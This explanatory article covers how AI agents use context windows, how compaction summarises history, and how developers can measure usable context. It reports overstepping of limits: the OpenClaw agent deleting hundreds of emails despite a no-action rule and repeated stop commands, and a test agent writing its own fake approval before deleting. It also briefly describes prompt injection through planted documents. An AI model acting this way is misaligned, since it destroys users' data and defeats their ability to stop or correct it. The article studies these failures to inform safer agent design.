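# Context Windows, Capability Limits and Agent Errors: Choosing a Model to Fit the Task

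## How an agent works and two ways its model can fall short

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. The tools may let it search files, send email, run programs or change a company's database, so an agent can finish work that would otherwise take a person dozens of actions. It can also make errors, including misoperations, which are actions the user did not want or had forbidden, such as deleting files without approval.

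Some agent errors result from the choice of model. The model's input may lack text that the task requires, or the model may use that text poorly. A model may also have all the text it needs and still be unable to do the work reliably. A developer choosing a model therefore has to check both how much text it can handle and how hard a task it can carry out, because a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

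### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the agent loop, executes tool calls and decides what text the model sees. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Most other agents follow the same pattern.

Suppose a user gives an agent access to a shared folder and asks it to free up space, adding, "Do not delete anything until I confirm." This is a standing instruction, a rule that stays in force for later steps. The harness assembles a prompt that starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. Most harnesses put the system prompt at the start of every model call and keep it unchanged. The tool descriptions come next (for example, one tool each for listing, reading, moving and deleting files), followed by the user's message.

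The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the listing tool and gives the folder's path. The harness runs the tool, appends the call and the list of files to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The model replies with a request to read a file, the harness appends the contents, and so on. The loop stops when the model produces an ordinary message for the user, perhaps a list of forty drafts that it proposes to delete. If the user answers, the harness appends the answer and the loop starts again, with all the earlier text still at the start of the prompt.

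A real first prompt contains more than this. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the harness also adds a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and networks a command can reach), guidance on when to ask for permission, any instructions the user keeps in configuration files, and the current working directory. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. From most weight to least, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

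The model keeps nothing between calls. What it learned in training stays the same, so each request has to include all the information specific to the task. Codex sends each request in full so that OpenAI's server doesn't have to store the earlier ones. Providers cache the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, which saves computation but doesn't increase the amount of information the model can use. Products with a "memory" feature generally save notes and put them back into the prompt later.

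The model cannot follow an instruction that is missing from the prompt, even if the user remembers typing it and can still see it on the screen. At best, training has made the model inclined to ask before it deletes things, which is a weaker protection than a rule the model can read.

### Tokens, context windows and model tiers

Models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A token is about three quarters of an English word, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at 60 to 80 words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's window as 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

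Windows of this size are large compared with ordinary documents. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages. But an agent's prompt grows with every step. If the first prompt takes 10,000 tokens and each tool call with its result adds 2,000, the hundredth prompt holds 10,000 + 99 × 2,000 = 208,000 tokens. Over those hundred prompts, the model processes about 10.9 million tokens, because the harness resends the whole history each time. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it returns to the user.

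When the history gets too long, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a shorter summary to free room in the window. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. The first version of this feature had the model write a summary. The current version gets back a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, so a user can't tell what was kept just by reading the list.

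The table shows figures as of November 2026. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *Models overview*. The Gemini figures come from Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, except for the output limit, which NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* takes from Google's model card. The context window for OpenAI's latest top model comes from OpenAI's *Compare models*, and the model's prices match those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

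| Model | Intended use, according to its developer | Context window (tokens) | Largest output (tokens) | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Demanding reasoning, long agentic work | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | $8 / $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Long-running coding and knowledge work | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | $4 / $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Speed combined with intelligence | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | $2 / $10 |
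| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High-volume classification, extraction and routing | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | from $0.10 / $0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | The hardest projects | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | $8 / $40 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Complex coding, analysis and business workflows | 1,000,000 | 64,000 in standard responses | $3 / $15 |

Some older models have much smaller context windows. Those of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 hold 200,000 tokens, which the agent in the example above would fill before its hundredth call.

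A model's tier is its place in its developer's range, which runs from small and cheap to large and expensive. The table lists Anthropic's four current tiers. Google sells Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen, in descending order, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes four tiers called Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Anthropic's most expensive model costs up to 80 times as much as its cheapest, but both have the same size context window. Window size therefore doesn't show which of them can do a difficult job, and a developer who compares only window sizes hasn't checked the other limit, capability.

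The tier is also a rough guide. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol comes within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. Google says a version of Neon for security work wrote more secure code than the larger Carbon on another benchmark. These are developers' claims about their own products, and each covers only one kind of work, but they are reason enough to test a cheaper model on the task before ruling it out.

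### Missing text and missing capability

The two causes are easiest to tell apart on the same task. One example is the shared folder from earlier, with the rule that the agent must not delete anything until the user confirms.

In one run, the folder holds hundreds of long documents. The agent reads them until the window is nearly full, and the harness compacts the history. The summary includes the user's goal of freeing up space and the forty old drafts the agent has found, but it leaves out the rule. The next prompt contains the goal, a list of files and a tool for deleting them, and the model calls the tool. The call is reasonable given that prompt, and a more expensive model might well have made it too. An agent deleted mail from an inbox in February 2026, and its user said it had lost an instruction in this way.

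In another run there are only twelve files, and the whole history is 5,000 tokens long. The agent proposes to delete the drafts from 2024, and the user agrees. The model then calls the deletion tool with a pattern that matches every file name containing "2024", which deletes that year's final annual report along with the drafts. A larger window would not have helped, because the list of files, the user's answer and the description of the tool were all in the prompt.

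The model may also fail at this task because it lacks capability. It may misread a request to archive files as a request to delete them, or choose the deletion tool when it should have moved them. It may leave out a required argument, in which case the call fails and usually does no harm. Or it may lose track of the plan, finish one subfolder and report that the whole job is done.

Missing text is hard to notice after compaction because the agent carries on as before, even if it has lost an instruction. If the harness instead lets the window overflow, the request fails, which is much easier to notice and therefore safer. Elastic, a search software company, documents this error as context_length_exceeded in its tool for building agents. The usual cause is a tool that returns too much data, for instance after someone asks for a summary of all errors from the past week, but a long conversation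 can also fill the window even when each result is small. Elastic recommends asking narrower questions, starting a new conversation or using a model with a larger window. Its lasting fix is to have tools return only the necessary fields.

In a less clear-cut case, the text is in the window but the model fails to use it because so much other text surrounds it. This belongs with the first cause if the same model handles the passage correctly in a short prompt. A model's usable context for a given task is the longest input with which it still does the task well, and this is often shorter than the context window.

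Unwanted text can also cause problems. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, where developers leave notes for coding agents. The company says unclear or conflicting guidance may make the model stop early, and it strongly recommends that developers audit such files.

Some apparent failures of capability are partly due to the harness. According to Google, Gemini 4 Neon scored 12.8% on SWE-sweep, a software engineering benchmark, with a harness called mini-SWE, and 39.0% with Google's Antigravity. Google is reporting on its own product, but a gap that wide suggests that a developer should test a model in the harness that will run it.

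### Why an agent's mistake costs more

When a chatbot misreads a question, it gives a bad answer, and a person still decides whether to act on it. An agent may run without that person, because the harness executes each tool call as soon as the model produces it, unless the developer has built in a check. The result then enters the history, where later steps rely on it.

How much this matters depends on the tool. Reading the wrong file wastes a little time and money. Moving a file to the wrong place is annoying, but someone can move it back. A payment, a sent email or the deletion of a file with no backup may be impossible to undo. A sandbox can limit the damage, but Bolin points out that the one in Codex covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

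OpenAI makes a similar distinction. One of its sample prompts tells the model to proceed without asking unless an action is "clearly destructive or irreversible". Another tells it to do all the preparation before deploying a change, writing to an outside application or publishing a site, and to leave the user's approval as the final step. These instructions help only while they are in the prompt, and only if the model correctly judges which actions are irreversible. A harness that blocks the deletion tool until a confirmation is recorded does not depend on either condition.

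### Mistakes, attacks and knowing breaches

A deleted file looks the same in a log whatever the reason. In the cases above, the agent made a mistake because it lacked the rule or handled the task badly. But an outsider might have planted a sentence in one of the folder's documents instructing the agent to delete the rest, an attack called prompt injection. Or the model might have had the rule in its context window, noted it in its reasoning and deleted the files anyway because that was the quickest way to free up space. In that last case it knowingly exceeded its instructions, and neither a larger window nor greater skill at the task would be an obvious remedy.

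Developers have begun to measure these things separately. For Gemini 4 Neon, Google reports resistance to planted instructions on one benchmark, a 0.09% rate of misaligned actions on its own safety tests, and 15% to 35% less overreach than Carbon. The last figure is relative, so developers cannot use it to work out how often Neon oversteps. A count of overreach is also not enough to determine whether the model misunderstood its limits or ignored them. Someone has to examine the prompt and the model's reasoning before the action.

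### What a developer has to know about the task

Before giving an agent tools, a developer needs answers to these questions about the task:

- How much text will the agent have to take in? The count includes tool results and the model's own output. In the shared folder the list of files is short, and the documents themselves may fill the window.
- Which standing instructions must hold until the last step? Here it is the rule about confirmation, which the user gave in an ordinary message and which a summary can therefore drop.
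- How many dependent steps are there, meaning steps whose correctness is needed for the later steps to come out right? A wrong judgement about which files are drafts spoils everything the agent does with the list.
- How much of the material comes from people whom the developer has no reason to trust? In a shared folder, anyone with access can add a document that the agent will read.
- Which actions are irreversible? Deletion is, unless there is a backup, whereas moving the drafts to an archive would leave the user time to object.

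## How to check whether a task fits a model's context window

A developer can work out in advance whether a task fits a model's context window. The calculation needs the overhead (the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any files that the harness always includes), the number of tokens that each step adds to the history, and room for the model's next output. The task fits if:

overhead + (tokens added per step × number of steps) + room for output ≤ context window

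If the harness compacts the history before the window is full, the more useful figure is the number of steps before the first compaction:

(compaction threshold − overhead) ÷ tokens added per step

### A worked example

Suppose an agent sorts an inbox. Its overhead is 20,000 tokens, and each email adds 400, including the call that opens it. The window holds 200,000 tokens, and the harness compacts the history at 90%, or 180,000 tokens, which leaves 20,000 for output. These figures are illustrative, but windows of about this size are still in use. *CypherTurn* (2026), a benchmark for database queries, lists 200,000 tokens for GLM-5 and 256,000 for Kimi K2.5.

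The developer tries the agent on 100 emails. The prompt grows to 20,000 + 100 × 400 = 60,000 tokens, less than a third of the window, and everything works. A user then connects an inbox with 3,000 emails. The prompt reaches the threshold after (180,000 − 20,000) ÷ 400 = 400 emails, and the harness compacts the history. If the summaries took up no room, this would happen every 400 emails, for a total of seven compactions. If each summary is 20,000 tokens long, every round after the first holds only 350 emails, and the total rises to eight.

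| Emails | Tokens needed without compaction | Compactions with a 200,000-token window | Compactions with a 1,000,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 420,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 1,220,000 | 7 | 1 |

The developer's test could not have revealed a problem with compaction, because no compaction took place. Even a million-token window would not hold the whole job.

Real histories are less regular than this. A single 60,000-token attachment takes up as much room as 150 ordinary emails, so a developer should check the largest tool results as well as the average. Agents also read the same file more than once. In *CORVUS*, Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) looked at 3,207 file reads by a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. They found that 834 (26%) were of files the agent had already read, and each added another full copy to the history. When they changed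 the harness to keep one current copy of each file, average input tokens per task fell by 9% to 50%, depending on the model and benchmark, and the agents solved about as many tasks as before.

Old tool results can take up most of the prompt. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes a search agent whose harness removes older results during a run. With this change, the agent's average number of tool calls rose from 29.5 to 54.9, but the 95th percentile of its context length fell from about 120,800 tokens to 28,300. For a new agent, logging the token count at each step of a few full-sized runs gives the best estimate of the context it needs.

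### What happens at the limit

The result depends on the harness. It may let the request fail, cut off the oldest part of the history, or compact it.

A failed request produces an error message, as in Elastic's product. Earlier signs may include slow replies, incomplete answers to broad questions and timeouts while the agent retrieves data. Elastic also displays token usage after each response, so users can see when they are nearing the limit.

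Truncation may happen without notice. The harness keeps the most recent turns and drops the older ones. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) lists this and summarising as common practices in agent software. If the harness protects only the system prompt, the user's first message, which often contains the task and its limits, is among the first things dropped. The user may notice only that the agent asks for something it already had or repeats work.

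Compaction can drop an instruction unnoticed, as in the shared-folder example, or fail without stopping the agent. *T1* (2026), which describes training agents to work in a command-line terminal, reports a run in which the requested summary length did not match the context budget. As a result, 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed, and the harness fell back on a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated work they had finished, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs hit their time limits. Someone who saw only the longer runs might have thought the agents were being thorough.

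A developer should therefore find out which of these things the harness does and at what token count, and make sure the harness logs each occurrence. The compaction threshold also has to leave enough room for the summary.

### Why models use long inputs less well

Even when everything fits, a model may do worse with a long prompt than with a short one. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some better tested than others.

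Even when the input fits in the window, the position of the relevant text can affect how well a model uses it. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared in the list. Models generally did best when it was at the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%, and at its lowest it was below the 56.1% the model scored with no passages. Each passage had at most 100 tokens, so even 30 of them came to no more than about 3,000 tokens. A version of the same model with a window four times as large did no better on inputs that fitted both.

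Later tests confirmed that position can matter but found different patterns. In *HELMET* (2024), which used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally favoured the most recent text, and with long inputs they often did better on facts in the middle than on facts at the start. This matters for agents because the user's original request sits near the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried 11 positions in a simple search task and found no notable difference. But when models had to copy a long text that repeated one word and included a single different word, they placed the different word most accurately if it came early. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will handle any particular part of the prompt reliably across tasks.

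Distracting text is another cause that researchers have tested directly. Chroma hid a sentence about the best writing tip from a college classmate in a long text and asked 18 models to find it. Accuracy fell when Chroma added a similar sentence about a tip from a professor or about the worst tip from the classmate. It fell further with four such sentences, and the effect grew with the length of the text. Chroma works on retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but it published its code, and researchers at NVIDIA had already seen much the same thing. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the model Yi-34B lost about 40 points at 256,000 tokens when all the surrounding text consisted of similar but irrelevant entries. An inbox with six emails about the same invoice poses this kind of difficulty.

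A third explanation is that a longer prompt spreads the model's attention over more tokens. To produce each token, a model assigns weights to the tokens before it. In the standard design these weights add up to one, so the relevant passage may get a smaller share as the prompt grows. *NoLiMa* (2025), a benchmark in which the question and the relevant passage share few words, attributes its results to the difficulty of attention in long contexts when there is no literal match to guide it. This is an inference from the models' behaviour, and it can't be the whole explanation.

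Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) give evidence for this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models could already solve and inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question. Separately, they asked the models to recite the information word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited it perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, yet its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. Accuracy still fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank spaces. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the information and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, the two small models they tested still lost between 7.9 and 50 points, depending on the task.

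Larger commercial models did better in the tests that padded prompts with blank spaces. GPT-4o still added numbers perfectly with 30,000 spaces in the prompt, but it lost 7 points on school mathematics problems, where Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2. The effect of length alone is therefore well established for small models but much less consistent for large ones.

After masking, only the distance between the information and the question remains, which suggests that the models had too little practice with such distances in training. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested this explanation by training a small model, Mistral 7B, on questions whose answers depended on short passages anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The retrained model largely overcame its difficulty with information in the middle of a text. But training on longer inputs is not always enough. Hsieh and colleagues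 found that a model trained on inputs of a million tokens did worse at 256,000 tokens than a version of the same model trained on inputs of 512,000.

### Advertised and usable length

For several years, model developers demonstrated long context windows with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester hides a sentence in a long document and asks the model to find it. Most models with long windows scored nearly perfectly, but the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence, so the test requires little more than matching those words.

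Hsieh and colleagues built RULER to measure more than this. Its 13 tasks include finding several items at once, following a chain of variables that refer to one another, picking out the most frequent words and answering questions among irrelevant paragraphs. They ran 17 models with 500 examples per task at each length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They set the pass mark at 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. All the models had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed at that length. GPT-4, with an advertised window of 128,000 tokens, passed up to 64,000. Yi-34B, with a window of 200,000, passed up to 32,000, and one version of Llama 3, with a window of a million, passed only up to 16,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro still passed at 128,000, the longest input tested.

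The pass mark is arbitrary, and a different one would produce different lengths. The kinds of error a model makes are at least as useful as these lengths to someone building an agent. Yi-34B returned incomplete lists when it had to find several items, and its score fell by about 15 points when the number of items rose from one to eight. In one task at 128,000 tokens, over 80% of its output was copied from the example in the prompt.

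*NoLiMa* tests whether models can find a hidden sentence without relying on words that match the question. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. At 32,000 tokens, 11 models scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. GPT-4o did better than most, but its score still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

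In a test closer to ordinary use, Chroma asked models 306 questions about earlier conversations and gave them either the full chat history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 replied in one case that it could not work out the number of days between two events because the dates were missing, even though they were in the prompt. A user who got this answer from an agent would probably conclude that the harness had dropped the text.

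Newer results show that the best models have improved a good deal. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 tokens and a million. Others fell abruptly, such as Claude Opus 4.5, which lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, and GLM-4.7, which went from 30.1 to 7.0 over the same range. A sudden drop like this may mean the input no longer fits, since even GLM-4.7's successor has a window of only 200,000 tokens. Models that reason before answering did better on average at every length.

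Losses at moderate lengths are also still common. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. One model showed no loss, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points. Most models also invented more answers about things not in the documents when the input was longer. GLM 4.5 Air did this 3.4% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% at 128,000. If an agent acts on its answers, an invented answer is worse than a failure to find anything.

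Small open models still lose accuracy as the input gets longer. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.4% on one of RULER's question-answering tasks at 4,000 tokens and 77.0% at 32,000. On NoLiMa, the same model fell from 36.7% to 17.2%. The paper's method, which changes how the model handles position, raised the NoLiMa scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but the score still dropped by almost half.

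The specific lengths from 2023 to 2025 are out of date for leading models and aren't a good reason to reject one. The more general finding, that usable context depends on the task and is often shorter than the window, still holds. ATLAS came out before Claude Opus 5.5 and the other latest models, so its scores don't show how well those models use their million-token windows.

### An agent with a long history

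Most of these tests require an answer rather than an action. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested agents that operate websites. The researchers took 56 tasks that such an agent had already completed successfully and split each into two parts. The second part left out a detail that the agent had to recall from the first. For example, the agent might first look for hotels near an airport and then have to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history was 25,000 to 150,000 tokens long. A run counted as a success only if the agent passed every checkpoint in the task.

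Without the unrelated records, the agents succeeded in roughly 40% to 50% of cases. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7%. The paper's abstract describes a drop to less than 10%, but o4-mini still succeeded in 21.2% of cases, down from 46.2%.

The agents often got stuck. GPT-4.1 looped in 44% of its runs, repeating the same ineffective action until it reached the step limit, despite instructions not to repeat its last action. Other agents explored the wrong part of a website or stopped after completing only part of the task. One agent, asked to find cruises from Miami to the Bahamas, returned to the right site, ran a general search for cruises and stopped. In the worst case, an agent mistook the last unrelated task for its own and reported that it was done.

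*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of research on agent failures, attributes these results mainly to loops and lost objectives rather than failed retrieval. The original study's figures suggest that retrieval was a large part of the problem. In 40% to 72% of runs, depending on the model, the agent never got back to the right website, and in many of these it carried on with the most recent unrelated task. In another 21% to 43%, it found the website but still failed.

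Chung and colleagues also tried having the model summarize what was relevant to the current task before each step. This gave three of the four models a modest improvement at 150,000 tokens. Du and colleagues had more success on simpler problems by asking the model to recite the relevant information and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model finds the right information.

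The web-agent results may reflect more than context length. Chung and colleagues also moved the agent to the website of the last unrelated task, so it had to recover from being in the wrong place. The tasks ran on live websites, which change, and the models date from 2025. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) attributes agents' decline mainly to the number of dependent steps rather than to length. Still, the web-agent test is realistic for an assistant that keeps a single history for days.

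### How to measure usable context for a task

Published scores can help a developer decide which models to try, but the developer has to test each model on the task itself to find out how much context it can use. In the inbox example, suppose the standing instruction is never to archive mail from the accountant. According to an earlier email, Marta Lind has taken over the accounts, and she sent the last email in the test. The agent should leave her email in the inbox. To know this, it has to connect the instruction, the earlier email and the last email. The developer can easily check whether the last email is still in the inbox.

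1. Run the short version first, with only the overhead and those three pieces. If the agent fails here, the cause is not length, and there is no point in testing longer prompts yet. Include some cases in which the last email is from someone else and the agent should archive it, because an agent that never archives anything would otherwise get full marks.

2. Pad the history to several lengths below the compaction threshold, for example 25,000, 60,000, 100,000, 140,000 and 175,000 tokens. Use the kind of material the agent will really see, such as other emails with their tool calls. Blank spaces or essays would make the test less realistic.

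3. Check that the padding doesn't change the task. Chroma searched its filler for other possible answers before using it. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) shows why this is necessary. With neutral padding of up to about 800 tokens, an agent made all 80 of its decisions correctly. An earlier version of the padding happened to introduce a new name for an item, and accuracy was only 75% to 80%. Here, a second person called Marta would have the same effect.

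4. At each length, put the email about Marta Lind at the start of the history, a quarter of the way through, in the middle, three quarters of the way through and near the end. Keep everything else the same.

5. Repeat each combination with different emails. Five lengths, five positions and 20 repeats make 500 runs. If each run is a single model call on a prepared history, they use about 50 million input tokens, which cost about $200 with Claude Opus 5.5 at its listed price. Each length then has 100 runs. Even if all 100 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

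6. Where the agent fails, run the case again and ask it to quote the text it relied on. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses citations in this way to test whether models really use the context. If the agent can't produce the email about Marta Lind, it probably didn't find it. If it quotes the email and archives her message anyway, it found the information but didn't use it. This should be a separate run, because reciting the text can itself improve the result.

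The usable context is the greatest length at which the agent meets the required success rate, both there and at all shorter lengths, wherever the relevant information appears in the context. The required rate depends on the action. A developer might accept one error in fifty for archiving emails, since someone can retrieve a wrongly archived email, but that would be far too many for permanent deletion.

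Suppose the agent performs well up to 100,000 tokens but clearly worse at 140,000. The developer should plan for 100,000, even though the harness would not compact the history until 180,000. That leaves room for (100,000 − 20,000) ÷ 400 = 200 emails at a time, so an inbox of 3,000 needs 15 batches. The measurement applies to one model in one harness, so the developer needs to run the test again after changing the model or adding a large set of tools.

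## How standing instructions are lost when the history is summarised

Splitting a job into batches that fit the window avoids compaction, but this isn't always possible. Once the harness summarises the older part of the history, a standing instruction from that part stays in force only if the summary includes it.

### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, it had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

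Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account on his weblog, along with a screenshot of her conversation with the agent. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, and twice told it to stop. The agent kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

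Yue wrote that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that during the compaction the agent "lost my original instruction". This is her own explanation, not the finding of a published investigation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes the explanation to her and relies on a single press report.

Gizmodo reported that the agent ended by acknowledging that it remembered the rule about approval and had "violated" it, which doesn't fit the compaction explanation so well. If the rule was in the prompt when the agent deleted the mail, compaction was not the cause. But the agent's statement is weak evidence that the rule was there, because by then the conversation may have contained Yue's complaints about it, and a model asked to explain an earlier action can only work from the text in its prompt. The prompt from just before the first deletion would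 show whether the rule was still present.

Her explanation accounts for the weeks without trouble, since a small inbox, like the 100 emails in the earlier example, never triggers compaction. The case became well known partly because of Yue's job. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that her post had close to 10 million views by early March.

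### A test that reproduced the failure

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, set up a similar inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, to test whether compaction could cause this. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a tool that deleted mail without confirmation. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with OpenClaw's compaction prompt. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going", but never approved a deletion.

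The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted mail in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the standing instruction. In one session, the summary also misstated the task as deleting promotional mail and spam, and the agent deleted ten messages.

The 100 sessions were not fully independent. The researchers ran the agent up to compaction 20 times and continued from each of the 20 summaries with five different phrases. Only five summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted mail in 2 of the 25 sessions that started from those five, and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Losing the instruction therefore made a deletion much more likely, although the agent still deleted nothing in most of the sessions without it.

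The researchers also repeated the test with the instruction restated in the user's first message after compaction. Sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. These failures were caused by limited capability rather than missing text, because the rule was in the newest message.

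### How often a summary keeps a user's rule

Wang and colleagues then built a larger set of tests called ConPACT. It covers "side constraints", which are the user's rules about how to do a task rather than part of its goal. They wrote 15 of these, such as a ban on opening files in a confidential folder, and inserted each into 50 long histories of three kinds: an agent using tools, a long research task and an ordinary chat. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the rule was still present after compaction. It agreed with a human annotator on all 50 cases that both judged.

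The table shows the percentage of rules that survived when they were in the user's first message. "Anthropic" and "Pi" are two published compaction prompts, and OpenClaw uses the Pi prompt. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini.

| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
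| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

On average, 17% of the rules were kept, but results varied widely. The average includes two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary and that lost almost all the rules. Without those two, the average is about 23%. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model in the table, kept about half of the rules overall. With the Pi prompt, it kept nearly all of them in research tasks but very few in chats, so a good result on one kind of history doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

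The chat results may exaggerate the problem. The researchers made each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations, and a summariser might reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as no longer applicable. But each 100,000-token research history came from a single task, and none of the compactors kept more than a fifth of the rules in those histories.

Rules that people had written for their own purposes were also usually lost. The researchers collected 126 of these rules from issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems, and paired each with the history of a coding agent that had worked on the issue. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of the rules. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, and the researchers noticed that some agents had restated the rule as they worked.

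Losing these natural rules did less harm than one might expect. In multiple-choice questions about what to do next, the model chose the option that obeyed the rule 80% to 86% of the time after compaction, compared with 93% to 98% when the researchers added the rule after the summary. Many of the rules probably covered things a competent programmer would do anyway, such as ignoring an irrelevant error message.

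### Why summaries leave rules out

Developers write compaction prompts so that the agent can continue the task. The Anthropic prompt in these tests specifies a summary that provides "continuity", and it mentions the current state, next steps and learnings. A rule against deleting mail fits none of these categories, and while the agent obeys it, there are no deletions, results or next steps to record. The history therefore contains little to remind the summariser of the rule.

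The Pi prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences. This helped in the tool-use and research histories, but 15 of the 20 inbox summaries written with the same prompt lost the instruction, so a heading for constraints is not enough to preserve it reliably.

Summaries are also very short. In the 100,000-token tests, the original history was on average 182 times as long as what remained after compaction. The length of a summary hardly depends on the length of the history. For tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with the Anthropic prompt wrote an average of 672 tokens when the history was 10,000 tokens long and 857 when it was 100,000. Retention on these histories reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as they grew longer.

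The rule's position also matters. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the start of a tool-use history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last user message. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the rule's distance from the request to write a summary, which comes after the history. When they halved the history to test this, retention rose to 59% for rules at the start but only to 81% for those at the end, as their explanation predicts. Unfortunately, users often give their rules at the start, along with the task.

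Users can make a summary a little more likely to keep a rule by introducing it as an important constraint. This raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3% with the Pi prompt, and from 9.1% to 22.0% with the Anthropic prompt. Repeating the rule in different messages also helped, but most of the gain came from the first ten repetitions, and there was little more after about thirty. Few users would want to repeat a rule ten times, and doing so would still not make retention reliable.

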